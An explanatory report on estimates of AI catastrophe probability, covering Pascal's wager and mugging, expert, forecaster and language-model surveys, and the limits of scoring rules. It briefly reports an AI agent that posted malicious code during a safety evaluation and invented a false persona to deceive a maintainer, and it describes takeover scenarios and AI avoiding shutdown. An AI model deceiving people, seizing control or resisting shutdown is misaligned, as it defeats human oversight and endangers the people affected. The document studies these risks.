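# Small probabilities of AI catastrophe: telling prudent precaution from Pascalian reasoning

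## What makes reasoning about a small probability Pascalian?

Reasoning about a small probability is Pascalian when its conclusion rests wholly on the size of the stakes, so that it would hold for almost any probability above zero. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that even a slim chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Philosophers take such arguments seriously because they seem to follow from a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, though most people find their conclusions absurd.

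The word "Pascalian" comes up in debates about AI because some researchers think AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and want governments and companies to act on that possibility now. Critics suspect that the case for acting now relies on the enormous size of the imagined loss to make up for a probability that is negligible or that nobody has established.

### The dispute of September 2026

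On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger posted on X the same day that he and others at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

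TMTPost's Chinese-language news brief *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reported that Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, and he says nobody has yet solved alignment for that case. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that the danger Hubinger described assumes a lack of proper safeguards.

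Such a figure is a subjective probability. It measures how strongly a person believes something, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and is not a count of past cases. People in the field call their own figure p(doom). Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Scribner reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

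Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, agreed with those who were worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him that September on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. By November he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would make the decisions on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip"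 if development runs as fast as possible.

A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano described the risk over one year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers continue without precautions that slow them down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

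### Putting the figures on one scale

Ten percent over a decade and 10% over a year are very different claims. To compare them, suppose the catastrophe has the same probability *a* in every year that it has not already happened. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *a*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *a*)^*T*. If *P* is the total probability over the period, then (1 − *a*)^*T* = 1 − *P*, which gives:

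annual risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 10% chance over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. Simple division gives 1%, which is close enough here, but it becomes less accurate as the total grows: 50% over ten years is 6.7% a year, not 5%. The length of the period also matters. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critique of Hubinger's number, took his decade to end in 2030. Ten percent over four years would be 2.6% a year, two and a half times what he stated.

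| Speaker | Event | Period | Stated probability | Annual risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% | more than 1.05% |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% | the same |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover, with development at full speed | 3 years | about 50% | about 21% |
| Amodei | "catastrophic outcome" | none given | 10% to 25% | no conversion possible |

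The last column assumes a constant rate, which suits a hazard like asteroid impact that changes little from one century to the next, but not a technology in rapid development. Hubinger thinks present models carry little risk, so most of his 10% must fall late in the decade. For example, a risk of 0.1% a year for five years and then 2% a year for another five also adds up to about 10%. Christiano likewise said that "much of the risk is further out". His two figures should not be derived from each other, because the coin flip assumes full speed and the interview figure does not.

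The formula also fails when the danger is a single event rather than a hazard that recurs every year. Someone might believe that superintelligence will arrive once, with a 10% chance that it proves uncontrollable. A risk of 1.05% a year adds up to 65% over a century, but this person would reject that total because they think most of the danger is over if humanity gets through the arrival safely.

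### From the wager to the mugging

Are these small probabilities? Next to the ones that gave Pascalian reasoning its name, they are huge.

Pascal's wager relies on the rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of −$100. The wager gives heaven infinite value. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so believing in God has a higher expected value than not believing, however doubtful God's existence may be. The best-known objection is that other religions also promise heaven, and that some god might reward unbelievers. If several options each offer some chance of an infinite reward, they all have infinite expected value, and the rule no longer gives a reason to choose one over another.

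In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, showed that the problem can arise without infinite stakes. In his thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. In a version the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, the mugger instead promises to return with a quintillion days of happy life if the victim hands over his wallet.

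Suppose the victim puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in a quadrillion (10^−15), and would give up one happy day to keep the wallet.

| Promised happy days | Expected gain in days |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 0.001 |
| 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 |
| 10^30 | 10^15 |

From the third row on, paying the mugger has a higher expected value than refusing. If the victim is more sceptical, the mugger can add zeros to the promised reward, because a large enough reward makes up for any fixed probability, however low.

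One defence is to believe the mugger less as he promises more. This works against a promise of a quintillion days, and Yudkowsky has said he would gladly put the chance that the mugger can deliver them below one in a quintillion. Yudkowsky designed his own version of the mugging so that this defence fails. Under one formal way of assigning probabilities, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But a very short description can name a very large number. For example, 3↑↑4 is a tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), which has about 3.6 trillion digits. Adding those few symbols to the mugger's promise lowers its probability far less than it raises the promised payoff.

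Someone who accepts the mugger's arithmetic however small the probability is committed to fanaticism, the view that any certain modest good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. For example, expected value favors a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10^15 people over saving 1,000 people for certain. Some philosophers defend fanaticism with formal arguments, so calling a position fanatical does not refute it.

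Pascalian reasoning is a way of arguing, while fanaticism is a view about which gambles are better. A simple test for Pascalian reasoning is whether the recommendation stays the same when the probability changes a thousandfold. A homeowner with a one-in-500 yearly chance of losing a $400,000 house has an expected loss of $800 and might sensibly pay $1,000 for insurance. At one in 500,000, the expected loss is 80 cents, and nobody would pay $1,000. The victim in Pascal's mugging would pay at either probability if the mugger promised enough.

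### Three complaints under one word

People who call AI risk Pascalian may mean that the probability is tiny. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to saying this in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). They disagree about what is likely to happen, and evidence could in principle settle the question.

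Or they may mean that someone made the probability up. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made this objection to Hubinger, arguing that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists facing COVID could work from earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, largely agrees, though he gives a figure himself. He told CNN that 10% to 20% was about right and, according to Scribner, that anyone giving such estimates is "just making a wild guess".

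Whether a probability is made up is separate from whether it is small. The odds of winning a lottery jackpot are tiny but known exactly, while Hubinger's figure is large but not based on any observed frequency. If the lack of data discredits "more than 10%", it equally discredits a confident "practically zero". Christiano does give reasons for his alarm. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported his example of an AI agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then created a false persona to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. This is evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but it falls far short of showing that the probability of catastrophe is 10% rather than 1%, so any such estimate still depends on judgment.

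The remaining complaint is that the stakes are astronomical. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) started from a textbook formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and noted that the exposure here could include every human life until the sun burns out. With exposure that large, almost any hazard looks intolerable.

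Whether an argument for action has to include future lives depends on the probability of catastrophe. About 8 billion people are alive now. A 10% chance that all of them die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, without counting future people. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to only 0.008 expected deaths, so the case for action would have to rest on future lives.

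### The charge and the usual reply

The case against AI policy is strongest when it combines these complaints. The harms of a pause or a strict licensing regime are near-term and fairly certain: delayed medicines, lost income, and more power for whoever issues the licences. The catastrophe has no precedent, and estimates of its probability are guesses that nobody can score for accuracy. If a sceptic cuts the estimate by a factor of a thousand and the advocate answers that extinction is so bad that the policy stands anyway, the advocate is no longer using the probability at all. The many-gods problem also returns, because at very low odds a delay might be just as likely to deprive humanity of an AI that would have prevented extinction from another cause.

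Defenders usually reply that they hold no such view. The blog essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws on conversations with people who work in AI safety, who put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them argued from a one-in-a-sextillion chance and septillions of future people. The essayist would say perhaps 1% if forced to choose, and does not find that Pascalian either, because about 1% of people have red hair and everyone reasons about chances of about that size.

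This answers the complaint about tiny probabilities, since a policy argument that starts from 10%, and would weaken at 0.01%, is not Pascalian in the sense defined here. But the reply doesn't show that 10% is right. The essayist concedes that a poll of the field overrepresents worried people, because those who conclude that AI threatens everyone are the ones who take jobs trying to prevent it. Surveys and forecasting panels that reach beyond the field give a wider range of estimates. A reader commenting on the essay raises another difficulty, that one person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even when the risk is not.

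Yudkowsky rejects the reasoning that critics attribute to people like him, which multiplies tiny probabilities by vast impacts to justify work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent loss. He argues that with AI, advanced biotechnology and other powerful technologies on the way, anyone who wants to protect the future should be able to find a danger with a middling probability, and should drop a project whose only path to success is very unlikely. He also regrets that "Pascal's mugging" has come to describe feeling pressured by any plea with high stakes. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes alone don't indicate a low probability. His position implies that if the chance of an AI catastrophe, or of preventing one, turned out to be minute, he could not justify the work by appealing to the size of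 the future.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin the conversation about regulating AI, and suspects that many forecasts are mainly small talk or bids for attention. But a government deciding on a licence or a pause still needs to know how probable the catastrophe is, what evidence supports that estimate, and what rule to use in judging whether a probability of that size and quality justifies the measure.

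## How are probabilities of AI catastrophe obtained, and what are they?

Researchers obtain probabilities of AI catastrophe by asking people, and lately AI models, to state them, a method called elicitation. The researchers choose respondents, describe an event, usually set a date by which it must happen, and combine the answers into one figure. These figures range from one in a million to one in two, and much of the variation comes from differences in the event and the date.

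Most studies report the median, the answer with as many respondents above it as below. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5%, while the mean (the ordinary average) is 17.2%.

### Forecasts of a dated catastrophe

The latest forecasts from human experts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. At its launch, the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

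In the ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

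The panel also gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

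The overall 2% by 2050 lies between the slow 1% and the rapid 5%, as it should. If these were the only two possible scenarios, and medians combined the way averages do, the chance *p* of rapid progress would have to satisfy 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2, which gives *p* = 25%. An earlier LEAP survey asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, and their average answer was 23%. This doesn't confirm the 25%, because an expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid can still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute first reported the 23% as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected under *Introducing LEAP*.

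In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to AI models, in a project described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The project uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute repeats the exercise weekly and takes the median of the models' probabilities, giving each model equal weight.

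On September 10 the ensemble put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The implied yearly risk rises from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% from then to 2030 and 0.29% in the 2030s and 2040s, then falls to 0.14% in the second half of the century. The first-year figure is about a thousandth of Christiano's 10% for an AI takeover within a year, although a takeover in his sense need not kill anyone.

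The ensemble's estimate for 2050 is 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2%. The individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute consulted them because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. But a model that searches the web can find the published human forecasts, so AIRO may not be a fully separate source of evidence.

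### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, gives a much higher figure. The researchers consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and then answer again.

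Experts rated 24 AI risks, each judging only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. Assuming that organizations and governments add no further safeguards, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical and cost-effective safeguards, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

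"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold, and a cyberattack that cost $150 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of "mass harm that could kill millions", which leaves out the financial and political harms that also counted as catastrophic. Adding up the 24 percentages would not give the chance that at least one of the risks would happen, because one event could count under several risks, and the experts never estimated that chance directly.

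We can use LEAP's ninth survey to estimate how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the definition of catastrophe. Besides the 10% catastrophe, the panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. With the same experts and deadline, lowering the harm threshold raised the median estimate from 2% to 62%.

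The experts saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying 62% by one quarter gives about a 16% chance by that year. They gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. MIT's 21.5% is about 70 times that 0.3%, but only about 1.3 times the 16%. The comparison with the 16% is rough because LEAP's smaller event has a lower death toll, covers every kind of AI failure and allows slightly more time, while MIT's figure is a mean for a single risk. Still, it suggests that the two groups of experts may hold fairly similar views about the next few years.

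### One undated question, three kinds of respondent

The best-known survey figure, a 5% chance of extinction or something close to it, comes from published AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues to answer the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025). About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part.

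In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The question had no deadline, so the absence of a catastrophe by any given date could not prove an answer too high. Among the 1,321 people who received this wording, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

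Grace and colleagues asked other randomly chosen respondents slightly different questions. When they added "within the next 100 years", the median stayed at 5%. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control advanced AI, it rose to 10%. A consistent group should not give these answers, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction (people might also use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone), and a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Either the more specific wording brought to mind a danger that the general wording did not, or many respondents have no settled estimate.

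The gap between the median and the mean also matters for policy. A government that trusted every respondent equally would average their answers, which puts the risk at 16.2%, more than three times the median. The median limits the influence of extreme answers, some of which may be careless. But when a minority of experts is seriously worried, the median doesn't show how worried they are. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

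People attending an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University answered nearly the same question very differently from the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, and their median fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The organizers offered bands instead of a free choice of number and asked more than two years after the survey of researchers, but the larger reason for the difference is probably that people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

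On November 6, 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put the researchers' main question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting and without web access (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a brief explanation. The median probability was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

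The models agree far more closely than the researchers do, but Kauk argues that this is not a consensus of 241 separate judges. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which may include the survey Kauk took the question from, and then adjust how the models answer. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. A figure of 10%, between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, is about what one would expect if the models were repeating published opinion.

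Averaging many models may add little accuracy if their errors are correlated. A standard formula shows that if *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two judges. The true correlation is unknown, and 0.5 is only an example. The close agreement between the models does not rule out an error that they all share.

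More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's answer rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as an echo. Kauk raises the possibility that models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability and that the pattern doesn't establish this. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates, but it raised the upper end of their intervals.

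### What happened when opponents debated

Surveys like these collect first reactions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was meant to improve on this by having people argue before they settled on a number. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI or other dangers. They made individual forecasts, wrote out their reasons, joined teams and revised their figures after discussion. Because outcomes in 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, the organizers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

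The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction by 2100, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. For extinction by 2030, they were 0.0001% (one in a million) and 0.02%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI catastrophe as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

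In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by effective altruists and by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video, and the median worried participant spent 31.

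The main question was about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world population stays below a million or yearly economic output stays below $1 trillion. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had not changed their estimates because of the arguments they had heard.

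### The estimates side by side

The annual equivalents below assume a constant yearly risk from the time of the answers to the deadline.

| Study and date of answers | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median | Spread | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 2% | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid (medians) | 0.08% |
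| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 35% (public) to 70% (superforecasters) | 3.9% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.47%; 6% | 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050 | 0.11%; 0.25% |
| MIT, September–November 2025 | Experts on the risk concerned, from a panel of 272 | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar, from AI with dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | 16.9% to 26.4% (margin of error of the mean) | 4.7% |
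| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 0% to 70% (middle 90%) | No conversion possible |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same | 100 years | 5% | Middle half of answers 19.9 points wide | 0.05% |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | The same | None | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% (middle 90%) | No conversion possible |
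| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2100 | 0.38% | About 0.0001% to 37% (middle 90% of both groups together, without answers of zero) | 0.005% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | The same | 2100 | 3% | As above | 0.04% |
| Debate, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | Group chosen for its low estimates | 0.0015% |
| Debate, 2023 | 11 worried specialists | The same | 2100 | 20% | Group chosen for its high estimates | 0.29% |

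All of these medians are far larger than the mugger's one in a quadrillion. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, or about one in 830, would mean 9.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone now alive. An argument for precaution could therefore start from that probability without counting future generations.

### What remains when the question is the same

When only the event in the question changed, the tournament experts' answer fell from 12% for catastrophe to 3% for extinction, and the LEAP experts' answer fell from 62% to 2%. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplied the LEAP experts' figure by about seventeen. The differences between Hubinger's 10% for extinction within ten years, a 5% with no date, and MIT's 21.5% therefore reflect different questions as much as different opinions.

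But estimates also differ a good deal when people are asked the same question, and the choice of respondents matters about as much as the wording. In the tournament, experts gave almost eight times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100, and nearly six times their figure for catastrophe. Researchers gave 5% on the undated question about extinction or disempowerment, while the Harvard audience gave about 50% on a slightly different version. Answers varied even more widely among the researchers themselves.

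When the forecasts were made does not clearly explain the differences either. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 5% probability of a catastrophe by 2050, and in 2026 the LEAP experts gave 2% for almost the same event. The institute recruited different people each time, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried as AI has advanced. The tournament's figure comes from 30 specialists, many of them from circles where concern about AI is common.

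The 2023 debate gives the best view of what people disagree about once they understand each other. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. That ratio is weak evidence about experts in general, since the institute had picked people from both ends of the range of opinion. When it asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of about 30. Part of the original gap came from the sceptics' belief that even an advanced AI would find it very hard to kill every human or keep the survivors from ever recovering.

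The two groups' estimates were closest when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and widened the event to include very low human well-being and major falls in population, as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If the sceptics are right, later generations will have centuries to deal with the danger, and a burdensome restriction today is much harder to justify.

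The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. By their own estimates, even one of the most informative tests they found would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 points.

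## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

People have reason to trust a forecast when similar past cases support it, when a tested theory implies it, or when the forecaster has often been right before. In 2024 the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of human extinction from AI meet none of these conditions.

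### The case for keeping the numbers out of policy

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash from past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

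Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Physics lets astronomers use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often giant asteroids strike. The nearest equivalent for AI is calculations that assume a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics, and even if it held, the calculations would not establish whether people could control such a system.

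That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than models. Some participants imagined an AI that talks system operators into handing over control, and others imagined an AI that seeks its resources in space and leaves Earth alone.

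The two authors do not object to such forecasts as research, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. They object to governments using such forecasts to justify restrictions, because they hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, would impose real costs on companies and users. The authors also call their case empirical, so better evidence could in principle overturn it.

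### What a track record can reveal

If nobody can justify the number, perhaps the forecaster's past success can. Forecasting tournaments measure success with scoring rules. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the two most common ones for a yes-or-no question, where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

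logarithmic score = ln(*f*)

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both rules. The worst Brier score is 2, and the worst logarithmic score is minus infinity. Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

| Stated probability of the event | Brier, if it does not happen | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it does not happen | Logarithmic, if it happens |
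|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000002 | 1.999996 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −∞ |

Rare events usually don't happen, and when they don't, a forecast of 1% scores almost as well as a forecast of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know every true probability. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under Brier scoring, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

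G's floor, ε = 0.01, affects only a fraction ε of the questions and worsens the score only slightly on each, so G's average loss per question is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Luck affects the scores far more, since the variance of a single score is about 0.1. Averaging over *N* questions reduces the typical effect of luck to √(0.1/*N*). For that to fall below G's loss, *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10^8, under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶, or 10^12, under the Brier rule. By comparison, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2015, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

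These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one may score better by luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events less likely than 1%, and the whole difference between F and G comes from them. So Narayanan and Kapoor's description of this kind of error as "empirically undetectable" is too strong for a 1% floor. But the test would still need about a thousand settled questions about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and no such collection exists. Smaller probabilities need more questions, and telling one in 100,000 from one in a million would take several hundred thousand.

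Forecasters like G exist. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses of forecasting bots, lists capping among the adjustments worth making to a bot's answers. Capping pulls extreme forecasts back toward the middle, which may improve a tournament score but make an estimate of a one-in-a-million risk far too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic scoring rule pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so someone with only a vague range in mind has a reason to choose the higher end. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. They get the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1%, even though they see a 50% chance that the risk is ten thousand times smaller than that. Whether this counts as inflation depends on how the number is used. For an expected value calculation,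 1% is correct. It misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the forecaster has good evidence for a risk of about 1%.

Some scholars want rules that punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating is so much worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagree, and would give policymakers unbiased forecasts and let them add caution afterwards. They argue that the public would stop believing forecasters once it learned that they shade their numbers for a good cause.

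### Two percent or one in 30 million

The answers also depend on the format of the question. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

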